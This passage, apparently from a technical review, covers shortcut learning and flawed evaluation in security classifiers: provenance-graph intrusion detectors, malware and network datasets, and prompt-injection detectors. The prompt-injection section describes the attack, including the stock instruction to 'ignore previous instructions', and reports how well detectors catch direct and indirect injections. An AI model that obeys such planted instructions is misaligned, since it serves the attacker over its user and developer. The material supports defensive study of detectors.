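These errors can spread to other classifiers because many researchers take their labels from VirusTotal. Their datasets then include packed benign programs labelled as malware. As with labels taken from detection rules, a test set labelled the same way will not reveal the mistake.

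### Program names in system-activity graphs

A system-activity graph, also called a provenance graph, records how processes, files and network connections affect one another. For example, it may show that a browser saved a file, the file started a new process, and that process contacted an outside server. Detectors for these graphs usually learn normal activity without attack labels, as Pikachu, Euler and Argus do.

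In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) compared four learned detectors (Orthrus, Velox, Magic and their own model, Theseus) with a simple allowlist. The allowlist flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in the training data, regardless of what the process does.

The comparison used four datasets from one DARPA exercise. Each learned detector raised an alert when a process scored higher than every benign process in a separate validation set. Of the learned detectors' averages over five training runs, the table shows the highest.

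| Dataset | F1, allowlist | F1, best learned | Precision, allowlist | Precision, best learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 (Velox) | 0.429 | 0.883 (Velox) |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 (all four) | 0.003 | 0.000 (all four) |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.008 (Theseus) | 0.057 | 0.067 (Theseus) |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.251 (Theseus) | 0.177 | 0.605 (Theseus) |

The allowlist had the highest F1 on all four datasets. It also led on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which, like F1, accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. But it was not a good detector. Its precision and F1 on Cadets imply a recall of about 1%. Velox found even fewer attack processes there, but its alerts were more often correct, so an analyst who needs only one good lead might prefer it.

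A high F1 on these datasets is no evidence that a detector has learned anything about behaviour, because an allowlist of program names can score higher. The results do not prove that the learned detectors relied on those names. On a working network, the allowlist would flag newly installed software and miss an intruder who used only programs already on the machine.

The best evidence in favour of learning comes from Theia, where Theseus reached an average precision of 0.551 and the next-best detector reached 0.088. The allowlist has no comparable score because it does not rank processes. When Guerra and colleagues lowered Theseus's alert threshold to 60% of its original value, its F1 rose to 0.623, more than twice the allowlist's, and its false positive rate was 0.03%, compared with 0.24% for the allowlist. They found this threshold by trying different values on the test data, so a defender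 could not have known in advance to choose it. But the result does show that Theseus ranked many attack processes above nearly all benign ones.

Guerra and colleagues suggest that Theia's richer records explain the difference. In Theia, 87% of the descriptive fields, such as file paths and command lines, are filled in, compared with 24% to 53% in the other datasets. Cadets has only 130 different command strings for nearly 225,000 processes, which leaves a model little to learn from. The researchers multiplied the share of completed fields by the entropy of their contents, a measure of variety, and obtained 6.72 for Theia and 1.74 to 3.97 for the others. The datasets also differ in their attacks and normal activity, so comparing only four cannot establish that richer records caused the better result.

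### How evaluation choices change detector scores

*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, September 2026) audits the released code of nine detectors for system-activity graphs and shows that a detector's published score can depend heavily on how its developers calculate it.

One of them, ThreaTrace, raised 994 alarms on Cadets. Only seven were for items labelled as part of the attack, a precision of 0.7%. ThreaTrace's own evaluation gives 93.8% for the same alarms because it counts a labelled item as detected if an alarm is within two steps of it in the graph, and does not count that alarm as false. This produces 12,847 detections and 843 false alarms, so the reported precision is 12,847/13,690. An alarm near an attack may help an analyst, but the 93.8% figure greatly overstates the share of alarms that point to the attack itself.

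Measured precision also depends on the labels. Orthrus's developers list 46 attack items in Cadets, while ThreaTrace's list has 12,852. With the shorter list, the same alarms have a precision of 3.7% when near misses count. Moon and colleagues do not decide which list is correct.

They also found that four released detectors, including Orthrus and Velox, use the test labels to choose a model or threshold. Developers save several versions of a model during training, and if they report the one with the best test score, the test labels affect the result even though the model never trains on them.

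Moon and colleagues measured this effect on 160 trained models, 40 for each combination of detector and dataset. They used attack detection precision (ADP), which is the share of separate attacks detected at least once, averaged over different levels of precision.

| Dataset | Detector | ADP, version chosen by test score | ADP, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.280 |
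| Cadets | Velox | 0.334 | 0.179 |
| Theia | Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Theia | Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 |

Each score fell by 0.16 to 0.33. Orthrus still led on Cadets and Velox on Theia, so the choice of version inflated the scores without changing which detector did better. The drop was not simply due to overtraining in the final versions, because when the researchers chose each model's version using the test scores of the other 39 models, the averages stayed within 0.04 of the final versions' averages.

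A programming error also gave Velox a clue about how active some items are. Velox was meant to read only fixed properties of each item, such as its name, and its developers concluded that detection does not require modelling patterns in the graph. But if an item appears as both the source and the target of events in a batch, the code multiplies its features by 1 + 1/d, where d is the number of events that target it. A feature with the value 1 becomes 2 if there is one such event and 1.5 if there are two.

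When item type was the only feature, correcting the error lowered ADP in all ten paired training runs, five on Cadets and five on Theia. With features based on words in names and paths, ADP fell on Cadets, but the effect on Theia was unclear. Guerra and colleagues ran Velox through PIDSMaker, a software package that contains the error, so their Velox results may also be affected.

### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

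Prompt injection is text meant to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. A common form tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. Detectors try to block such attacks before they reach the language model. If "ignore" occurs mostly in the malicious training examples, a detector may learn to treat the word itself as an attack.

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) give the example of a programmer who asks whether a warning in some code can be ignored. ProtectAIv2, one of the leading detectors at the time, classified the question as an attack.

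To test for such errors, Li and Liu created NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. To find these words, they compared word frequencies in collections of malicious and benign prompts, then used a language model and three human reviewers to remove unsuitable ones. They had the language model write 113 prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and checked by hand that all were harmless.

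Four open-source detectors (Deepset, Fmops, PromptGuard and ProtectAIv2) classified fewer than 60% of these prompts correctly. Every prompt is benign, so the detectors raised false alarms on more than 40% of them. A detector that never raises an alert would score 100%, which is a more useful baseline than Li and Liu's 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The false-alarm rate should be lower in daily use because ordinary users' prompts contain fewer trigger words.

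A detector that misses attacks can also score well on NotInject. Two other systems, LakeraGuard and LlamaGuard3, did well on its harmless prompts but were weaker at detecting real attacks. Li and Liu therefore averaged accuracy on ordinary benign prompts, attacks and NotInject. Their own detector, InjecGuard, averaged over 83%.

But InjecGuard may have had an advantage on NotInject. Its training data included 1,000 benign prompts that Li and Liu generated to counter its bias towards certain words. They used the same language model as for NotInject and again put one, two or three such words in each prompt. The training prompts did not come from NotInject, but InjecGuard could have learned to recognise their style as benign.

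More recent models raise fewer false alarms on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guard models, which screen text for unsafe content.

| Model | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | Not given here | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The increase in false alarms with the number of trigger words suggests that some models still rely on those words, but the counts are small. Granite's 10.62% false-alarm rate is 12 of 113 prompts, and Qwen3Guard's 3.54% is four. LLaDA-Guard, the model the paper introduces, raised no false alarms, but NotInject results alone cannot show whether the model detects attacks.

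### Tests on unseen prompt datasets

Besides relying on trigger words, a classifier may recognise which dataset a prompt came from by its format, topic or style. Fomin (2026) tested this in *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper from the security company Zenity, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts include prompt injections, direct requests for harmful content and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to know the label.

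Fomin's main classifier is a logistic regression that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both the training and test data, with training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out. Fomin combined two closely related datasets, which resulted in 17 such tests.

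| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The effect on false alarms is clearest in the Enron dataset, a collection of ordinary company emails. The Llama-based classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when its training data included other emails from the dataset, and 17.4% when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training. The two figures come from different samples, but sampling differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The classifier flagged only 0.4% of prompts from Dolly, another benign dataset, even when Dolly was left out of training. A low false alarm rate on one unseen dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

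A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations with 89.1% accuracy, and from a sparser version of them with 96.6% accuracy. Always choosing the largest dataset would be correct about 14% of the time. The activations therefore contain the information needed for a shortcut, but this does not prove that the malicious-prompt classifier uses it.

Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop in AUC. Deleting 14 features that depended strongly on particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated for them. An unseen dataset may also contain unfamiliar kinds of attack, which would be difficult even for a classifier without shortcuts. Part of the drop may come from the calculation, because the AUC for unseen datasets combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers whose best thresholds vary widely.

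A test on an unseen dataset can still be too easy if the training data contain similar prompts from other datasets. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), another evaluation, Gate AI, removes duplicates across datasets before holding out each one for testing. It also sets a single alert threshold with a low false positive rate to check whether that threshold works on new data.

Fomin found that ProtectAI's second version flagged only 4.2% of benign prompts in this collection, although it had flagged more than 40% of those in NotInject. But it detected just 8% of indirect injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in material such as an email or web page. Deepset's detector found 99.8% of malicious prompts but also flagged 82.4% of benign ones.

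## Checking the data before training

Developers can find many shortcuts before they train the full model, because the cause often shows up in simple counts. A table of app stores would have revealed the problem in the Android data, and a list of source hosts the one in LANL. The audit below starts with the checks that take the least effort. Its stopping rules are practical judgements. Stopping means collecting better data or narrowing the claim before continuing.

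| Step | What goes in | What comes out | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace the labels | Labelled records, red-team logs, detection rules, raw recordings | The origin of every label; counts of attacking hosts, accounts, recordings and campaigns | Nobody knows where a class's labels came from, or one host or campaign supplied nearly all the attacks |
| 2. Cross-tabulate | Labels, host roles, sites, times, data sources | Malicious and benign counts for each group | A group contains almost nothing but one class |
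| 3. Train a suspect-field baseline | The suspect fields alone, split as for the full model | The baseline's scores beside the full model's | The baseline nearly matches the full model |
| 4. Predict the environment | The remaining features, with host, role, site or dataset as the target | Performance compared with guessing | The features reveal an environment that step 2 linked to the label |

### Tracing labels and counting attacks

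The dataset needs a column that records where each label came from, such as a red-team log entry, a detection rule or an analyst's decision. Benign records that nobody examined need their own value in this column. Any field that helped determine a label goes on the list of suspect fields for step 3.

A label can be wrong even when its origin is known, so someone has to check it against the raw data. Flood and colleagues made this manageable for more than 65 attack classes by grouping flows with the same destination port and nearly the same number of bytes in each direction. They looked up a sample flow from each group in the packet recording and answered six yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it matched its label and whether the attack ran to completion. In the denial-of-service class of the TON IoT dataset, 55% of the working flows were DNS requests. Several classes in other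 datasets contained attacks on closed ports, which could not succeed.

A large number of malicious records may come from very few attacks. In one recording of the botnet dataset CTU-13, 97.8% of the malicious flows related to a basic port scan. If one group of records makes up more than a quarter of a class, Flood and colleagues treat that as a sign of poor diversity.

The invented logon data might contain 1,000 malicious logons but only six source hosts, nine accounts and one exercise. No split of those data could test the model on a different attacker. Kostas and colleagues note that some intrusion datasets also have only one file for each attack, so researchers cannot train on one recording of an attack and test on another.

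### Tabulating the label against the environment

The tables should include host role, site, time and data source even if the model won't use them as features, because other fields may reveal them. In the invented logon data, the row for admin hosts contains 950 malicious logons and 99 benign ones. That imbalance is reason enough for the developers to stop the project until they have compared it with ordinary traffic on the live network.

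Developers should also count the distinct hosts in each cell. If the 99 benign logons came from two machines, the model would learn how those two machines behave, which may not be how administrators behave in general. An empty cell is worse than a small one, because developers can give more weight to scarce benign admin logons, but weighting can't make up for having none.

A table that combines two environment variables, such as site and week, can reveal gaps that don't appear in a separate table for each. For example, a dataset may contain benign logons from both sites and both weeks, but in each week have none from the site under attack.

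### Training a baseline on suspect fields

Suspect fields include identifiers, timestamps, fields used for labelling, and any feature calculated from these. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022) point out in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion* that several published detectors used averages grouped by IP address. In most test networks, each machine is either an attacker or a victim throughout, so these averages still separate the two.

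The baseline should use the same split and performance measures as the full model. In the invented logon data, a baseline that uses only the role flags exactly the same logons as the model that also uses the behaviour feature, so the developers should stop.

D'hooge and colleagues ran this kind of test on ten intrusion datasets. They trained a random forest on only the destination port, using equal numbers of malicious and benign flows, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows the nine datasets that include the port itself.

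| Dataset | Accuracy with destination port alone |
|---|---|
| CIDDS-002 | 96.3% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 91.8% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75.7% |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 71.6% |
| CIDDS-001 | 71.2% |
| CTU-13 | 70.6% |
| ISCX-IDS2012 | 66.3% |

The tenth dataset, NSL-KDD, has a "service" field instead of a port field. The service field alone gave 90.0% on a random split and 75.4% on the official split, whose test set contains new attacks.

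Accuracy was high where attacks were spread across many ports while the simulated users kept to a few, as in the port scans of CIDDS-002. It was only 55% to 64% for the infiltration attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, because benign and malicious flows used the same common ports about equally often. The baseline for CIC-IDS2017 flagged about 15% of the benign flows left over after balancing. None of these baselines would make a useful detector, but they show how much of a published score the port could explain.

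D'hooge and colleagues recommend always deleting the port. They concede that it could help identify attacks on a particular service, but argue that the datasets do not balance benign and malicious use of each port, so the port by itself separates the classes. This is a good reason to distrust the port in these datasets, but a weaker reason to exclude it on a live network, where developers can measure how often ordinary traffic uses each port.

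A simple baseline can match a complicated model even without obvious identifiers. LUCID, a neural network that detects denial-of-service attacks, uses ten features from each of a flow's first ten packets. Flood and colleagues replaced these 100 values with three totals (two measures of size and the flow's duration) and trained a random forest. Both models reached an accuracy of 99.7% on CIC-IDS2017. All the denial-of-service attacks in this dataset targeted the same default web page, so 97% of them produced responses of almost the same size, a size that never occurred in the benign traffic.

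For each attack class, Flood and colleagues also trained a separate model on each feature. In 38 of the 65 classes for which they published a score, a single feature reached an F1 of at least 0.95. In *Castles Built on Sand* (2023), D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues tested simpler rules that made only one comparison per feature, such as "more than 500 bytes". They first removed metadata and other fields that they had already identified as contaminants. On a combined collection of datasets, averaging these rules still gave an AUC of 0.973 for password guessing and 0.979 for botnets. No rule did better than guessing on CTU-13, but a single feature could still reveal the label there, because one comparison cannot pick out values in the middle of a range.

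A high baseline score does not prove that the full model uses the suspect fields. Language researchers met the same problem in tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where a model that reads only the second sentence can often guess the answer. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found that models given both sentences solved many cases that the partial model got wrong. The paper treats a high baseline score as a warning. For a security classifier, that warning is still reason enough to stop, because the test score doesn't show whether the full model has learned anything more.

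### Predicting the environment from the remaining features

Other fields may still identify a machine after its host name is deleted. *Device identification using optimized digital footprints* (2022) describes a method that recognises devices by their packet headers even when their IP and hardware addresses change. *Communication Traffic Characteristics Reveal an IoT Devices Identity* (2024) reports earlier work that fingerprinted devices using only the TCP window size and packet length of 100 consecutive packets. An auditor can use the same approach to check whether deleting an identifier has worked.

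The test resembles "Name That Dataset", which Torralba and Efros introduced in 2011 to measure bias in image collections. According to *Name that manufacturer* (2020), their classifier identified which of 12 datasets an image came from with 39% accuracy, compared with 8% for guessing. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes such tests as widely used, for example on 15 collections of brain scans. Fomin's classifier, which predicts the source of a prompt, is a similar test on security data.

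In the invented logon data, developers delete the host name and role, then train a model to predict the role from the two clues introduced earlier, a remote-management port and contact with more than 20 machines that day. They should use only benign logons, because otherwise the model might recognise admin hosts by the attacks that came from them. If the model predicts "admin host" whenever both clues are present, it finds about 42 of the 99 benign admin logons and wrongly picks about 69 of the 98,901 others. This means 38% of its "admin host" predictions are correct, although only one benign logon in 1,000 comes from an admin host. Accuracy would not reveal this success because admin hosts are so rare.

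Being able to predict the environment is a problem only when the environment also predicts the label, as the role does here. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) found that its image classifiers had learned features that were useful for other tasks, so they had not just memorised quirks of each dataset. Two companies may likewise have recognisably different traffic because they do different work.

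*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) notes that dataset classification needs several datasets to compare. Developers with data from only one network can still test whether a model can predict a sample's host, role or recording day, but they cannot discover what is peculiar to the network as a whole.

### Mutual information and AMI

With hundreds of fields, developers also need a way to decide which to examine first. One measure for this is mutual information, another name for the information gain in the decision-tree example. For a feature X and the label Y, it is:

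I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over all combinations of feature value and label. Here p(x, y) is the share of records with that combination, and p(x) p(y) is the share expected if the feature and label were independent. If they are independent, every logarithm is zero, so the sum is zero.

Mutual information favours features with many values. A unique record number identifies every label in the training data but is useless for new records. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this by subtracting E[I], the average mutual information that would result from shuffling the labels at random. In the version used below, H is entropy:

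AMI = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I])

For the record number, I and E[I] are equal, so the AMI is 0. Two groupings that match perfectly have an AMI of 1. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) recommends AMI over the adjusted Rand index when the groups are unbalanced and some are small, which is the case when attacks are rare.

For the role in the invented logon data, the calculation is as follows:

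| Source and label | p(x, y) | p(x) p(y) | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admin host, malicious | 0.00950 | 0.00010 | 0.0618 |
| Admin host, benign | 0.00099 | 0.01039 | −0.0034 |
| Other host, malicious | 0.00050 | 0.00990 | −0.0022 |
| Other host, benign | 0.98901 | 0.97961 | 0.0136 |

The contributions add up to about 0.070 bits, out of the label's entropy of 0.081 bits. The role's entropy is slightly larger, at 0.084 bits, so it is the denominator. With 100,000 records, E[I] is negligible (about 0.000007 bits), so the AMI is 0.070/0.084, or about 0.83. *FastAMI* (2023) divides by the average of the two entropies, which would give 0.85, so scores are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

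The behaviour feature (whether a program read stored passwords shortly before the logon) has a mutual information of 0.042 bits and an entropy of 0.129, so its AMI is 0.33. On the live network, the role's AMI is just below zero, because chance could easily produce two attacks from admin hosts out of 20. AMI can be negative when the association is weaker than chance would give on average (*Clustering COVID-19 Lung Scans*, 2020).

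AMI can also rank a serious leak far too low when the label has only two values and attacks are rare. Suppose the 100,000 logons come from 1,000 equally active hosts, and ten of those hosts produce all the malicious logons and no benign ones. The host name determines every label, but its AMI is only about 0.007 because its entropy is about 10 bits and the label's is 0.081 bits. To catch such cases, developers can also compute a score with H(Y) − E[I] as the denominator, which gives the host name a 1.

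### BiasSeeker

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, use AMI in BiasSeeker, a partly automated tool that looks for shortcuts in encrypted network traffic. It works as follows:

1. The packet-analysis program tshark extracts every field from each packet, and BiasSeeker converts the values to numbers.
2. BiasSeeker discards constant fields, fields with little variety and trivial ones such as the packet's number in the recording.
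3. It calculates the AMI between each remaining field and the label, and ranks the fields.
4. A person examines the highest-ranked fields and sorts the suspects into three categories.

| Category | Examples | How to check or treat the field |
|---|---|---|
| Data-leakage identifiers | IP addresses, ports, server names | Use knowledge of how the data were labelled; usually remove the field |
| Relative artefacts | TCP sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps | Replace absolute values with differences and see whether AMI falls |
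| Task-agnostic fields | TCP window size, checksums, TTL | Compare the field's distribution on different networks |

Wang and colleagues applied the tool to 19 public datasets for classifying VPN traffic, malware traffic and encrypted applications. Most labels name an application or malware family, so there are many classes and the problem with rare attacks is less severe. IP addresses and ports ranked near the top in all three tasks. Replacing absolute values with relative ones lowered AMI most in the malware data, especially for timestamps.

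One study compared traffic from the same applications on a stable 100 Mbps network and on a 10 Mbps network with delays and lost packets. It measured how much each feature changed using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence was 2.36 for TCP window size, 0.53 for TCP flags, 0.06 for TCP length and 0.05 for IP length. A model that relied on window size could therefore fail when the connection changed, even if the applications stayed the same.

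Wang and colleagues tested the effect on accuracy in six of the 19 datasets. The table gives the results for NetMamba, a pre-trained neural network, with the suspect fields intact and with some set to zero.

| Dataset | All fields | Addresses and ports set to zero | Server name set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 | 94.72% | 92.13% | 92.94% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 98.91% | 97.33% | 98.62% |
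| ISCXVPN2016 | 88.47% | 83.14% | 88.58% |
| SurfsharkVPN | 96.19% | 94.05% | 97.76% |
| USTC-TFC2016 | 97.99% | 96.56% | 98.40% |
| Ransomware | 39.05% | 28.71% | 37.85% |

Removing addresses and ports lowered accuracy on all six datasets, by 1.4 to 10.3 points. Wang and colleagues write that removing server names also lowered accuracy consistently, but NetMamba was slightly more accurate without them on three of the six datasets.

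These tests split each dataset's flows at random, so they cannot show whether removing the fields would help on another network. A small drop may mean that the model relied little on a field, or that other fields supplied the same information. The evidence supports using BiasSeeker to shorten the list of fields for a person to inspect, but it does not show how many shortcuts the tool misses.

### Genuine associations and hidden combinations

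A field can have a high AMI because it reflects what attackers do. In the logon example, the behaviour feature would rank second, after the role, and deleting both would remove the best sign of an attack. Wang and colleagues accept that a high AMI does not prove that a field is a shortcut. Their example is the server name, which may be a valid clue to an application but a fragile clue to malware that changes its servers.

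Data from another environment can help show whether a feature reflects the attack or the test set-up. Flood and colleagues found that the initial TCP window size identified the DoS Hulk attack almost perfectly in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. In CIC-IDS2017, a model that used this feature classified no flows from the same attack correctly. The window size evidently depended on the test set-up.

A low AMI does not rule out a shortcut either, because two features can each be independent of the label and still determine it together. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' premise that any feature a model exploits as a shortcut must have some mutual information with the label, from which they conclude that shortcuts should appear near the top of the ranking.

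Suppose a red team attacks site A in the first week and site B in the second, and each week the developers collect benign logons only from the other site. The counts are invented.

| Site | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 250 malicious | 250 benign |
| B | 250 benign | 250 malicious |

Half the logons at each site and half the logons in each week are malicious. Site and week therefore each have zero mutual information with the label, but together they provide the label's full 1 bit of information. A decision tree can classify every logon correctly by splitting on site and then on week, without using any sign of an attack.

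Perfectly balanced cases like this are probably rare. But the second part of the argument also fails when the balance is imperfect, because a field with a small amount of mutual information may still rank too low for anyone to inspect.

One-feature baselines also miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of features. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) makes a related point about language data, where some patterns are visible only in the full input, so a partial-input baseline's failure can rule out only patterns visible in that part. A baseline trained on the site and week together would find the shortcut above, as would a table of both variables against the label. Testing every pair among 55 features takes 1,485 comparisons, which is feasible, but the number grows quickly with larger combinations.

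Removing only some of the suspect fields can also mislead, because the fields can interact. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) trained boosted decision trees on UNSW-NB15 and tested them on a dataset from the CIC collection. With one set of suspect features removed, F1 on the second dataset was 0.049. Removing more features lowered it to 0.028, and only a much more drastic deletion raised it to 0.81. According to the paper, the classifier performs close to chance even at that F1. On UNSW-NB15, F1 stayed at about 0.997 throughout.

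## Testing on hosts, attacks and sites kept out of training

Checks on the data can miss a shortcut that depends on a combination of fields. A test in a new environment can reveal such a shortcut even if nobody knows which fields are responsible, because the model's score falls when the shortcut stops working.

A random split does not reveal this problem, because almost every host in the test set also appears in the training set. In an 80/20 split, the chance that a host with ten logons has none in the training set is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The split also preserves the link between host role and label, so a model that flags admin hosts scores well.

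### How a group holdout works

A group holdout keeps whole units, such as hosts or sites, out of training:

1. **Choose the unit.** It should be whatever will be new when the model is in use. A company that plans to use the model on its own network next year should hold out a later period, while a vendor with new customers should hold out sites.
2. **Assign whole units.** Put all of a unit's records in the training set or all of them in the test set. If the unit is a host, leave out logons that connect a training host to a test host.
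3. **Fit everything on the training units.** This includes scaling, limits for extreme values, feature selection and the alert threshold, as well as the model itself.
4. **Test the finished model.** Developers who change the model after seeing the results need new units for the next test.
5. **Report each unit separately.** If recall at four sites is 98%, 97%, 99% and 2% (invented figures), the average of 74% describes none of them.

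The third step is easy to get wrong. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* set its limits for extreme values using only the training network, but chose among three feature sets by their F1 on the second network. The F1 of 0.81 on that network is therefore the best of three attempts. A test on data that had not influenced any choice would have required a third network.

### What each holdout can expose

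| Held-out unit | Shortcuts it can expose | Shortcuts it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Host names and values peculiar to one machine | Host role, because a new admin host is still an admin host |
| Account | Account names | Prefixes such as "adm-", or a source host that several accounts share |
| Recording | Session numbers and near-identical neighbouring records | Dates, addresses and tools that other recordings share |
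| Attack campaign | One attacker's hosts, tools and working hours | Gaps in the benign data and habits common to all the campaigns |
| Time | Information from the future and clues that expire | Anything stable at the site, such as addresses and host roles |
| Site | Local addresses, schedules and recording equipment | Collection and labelling habits common to all the sites |

Bai and colleagues' test on unseen hosts could reveal a model that had memorised particular machines, but not one that flagged every machine with the same role. Similarly, Roy and Minu's timestamp shortcut still worked when the data was split by recording, because other recordings came from the same period.

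Test data will expose the rule that admin hosts are malicious only if a host's role does not predict its label in those data. Data from another campaign meet this condition if the attackers worked mainly from ordinary laptops, and data from another site meet it if the benign portion includes a realistic number of administrators' logons. If every site leaves its admin hosts out of the logs, the rule will pass the test at all of them.

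Developers can combine holdouts, for example by testing on new hosts in a later month. This makes the test stricter but leaves fewer attacks for training and testing.

### Time order in malware tests

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out three rules for testing malware classifiers:

- Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
- Malicious and benign samples must come from the same period.
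- The share of malware in the test set must match its share in actual use.

They applied the rules to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The table gives the F1 scores of two classifiers. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses the Drebin features from the app-store experiment, and MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses the order in which an app's functions call one another.

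| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation, ignoring dates | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Cross-validation with random folds inflates the classifiers' scores because malware comes in families of similar programs. Random folds usually put at least one member of each family in the training set, whereas in use some families are new.

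The third test allows a different shortcut. If the malicious apps are older than the benign ones, a classifier can separate them by whether they call functions that Android added after the malicious apps were made. This may explain why both classifiers did better on this test than on the last one, although the two tests also used different apps.

Even when the training data predates the test data, a test set with too much malware can inflate a classifier's score. Pendlebury and colleagues kept the dates in order and trained MaMaDroid on data with 90% malware. Its F1 was 0.30 on a test set with 10% malware and 0.96 on one with 90%.

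They also proposed Area Under Time (AUT), which summarises performance over a series of months. It averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring months, then averages the results. For example, hypothetical monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would give an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. Over 24 months, AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network with Drebin's features. Drebin did better than the neural network in the first few months, so the better choice depends partly on how often defenders can retrain.

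Drebin's fall from 0.91 to 0.58 reflects both the loss of familiar families and real changes in malware. A test that held out whole families from the same months would help separate the two effects. A model's results in one later period also don't establish how it will do in the next. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may not perform consistently over time, even with retraining.

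### Training on one network and testing on another

Researchers often approximate a site holdout by training on one public dataset and testing on another. In *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024) used CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, each in its original form and in a version with recalculated features. They removed IP addresses and timestamps, then trained four types of classifier.

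In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four small models on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset from an industrial test network, and tested them without retraining on two other datasets, Gotham and WUSTL-IIoT-2021. All the models used the same 16 features, which cover port categories, protocols and TCP flags.

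In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) always took benign traffic from the home network and varied only the attacks, which came from several datasets. They trained a separate random forest for each type of attack.

The table compares the main results. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

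| Study | Training data | Test data from elsewhere | Score at home | Score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantone and colleagues | One of the two CIC networks | The other CIC network | MCC 0.946 | MCC 0.294 |
| Hakim and colleagues | Edge-IIoTset | Gotham | F1 0.97 | F1 0.18–0.28 |
| Hakim and colleagues | Edge-IIoTset | WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | F1 0.97 | F1 0.09–0.13 |
| Apruzzese and colleagues | CTU-13 | CTU-13 benign traffic, botnets from several datasets | F1 0.98 | F1 0.80 |

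The F1 of 0.80 for CTU-13 probably overstates how well the detectors did on unfamiliar botnets, because the average apparently includes CTU-13's own five botnet types. If every type counts equally in that average, F1 on the three types from other datasets was only about 0.50. Apruzzese and colleagues also used labelled samples of each unfamiliar attack to choose the detector that handled it best, which a defender facing a new attack could not do.

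A model's score on test data from the same source as its training data is also a poor guide to which model will work best elsewhere. On the recalculated 2018 data, Cantone and colleagues' decision tree had an MCC of 0.998 and their linear classifier 0.913. On the 2017 data, the tree's MCC fell to 0.012 and the linear classifier's to 0.604. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test*, boosted decision trees and the language model RoBERTa tied on the network they were trained on. On the other network, RoBERTa's F1 was 15 points lower than that of the trees, and it flagged 78% of benign flows.

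### Separating lost shortcuts from mismatched data

A lower score on another dataset does not prove that the model relied on a shortcut, because the second dataset may lack some of the features, measure them differently or contain other attacks. For example, WUSTL-IIoT-2021 has no TCP flags, so Hakim and colleagues set those features to zero. Apruzzese and colleagues warn that one program may record a flow's duration in seconds and another in milliseconds.

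Unfamiliar attacks can also lower the score. The CTU-13 detectors, which Apruzzese and colleagues had trained only on botnets, had an F1 of 0.38 on denial-of-service attacks. They could have scored this low without having learned any shortcut. The two networks in *A Three-Axis Stress Test* have the same features but almost no attack types in common, so its results also don't separate the effect of shortcuts from that of unfamiliar attacks.

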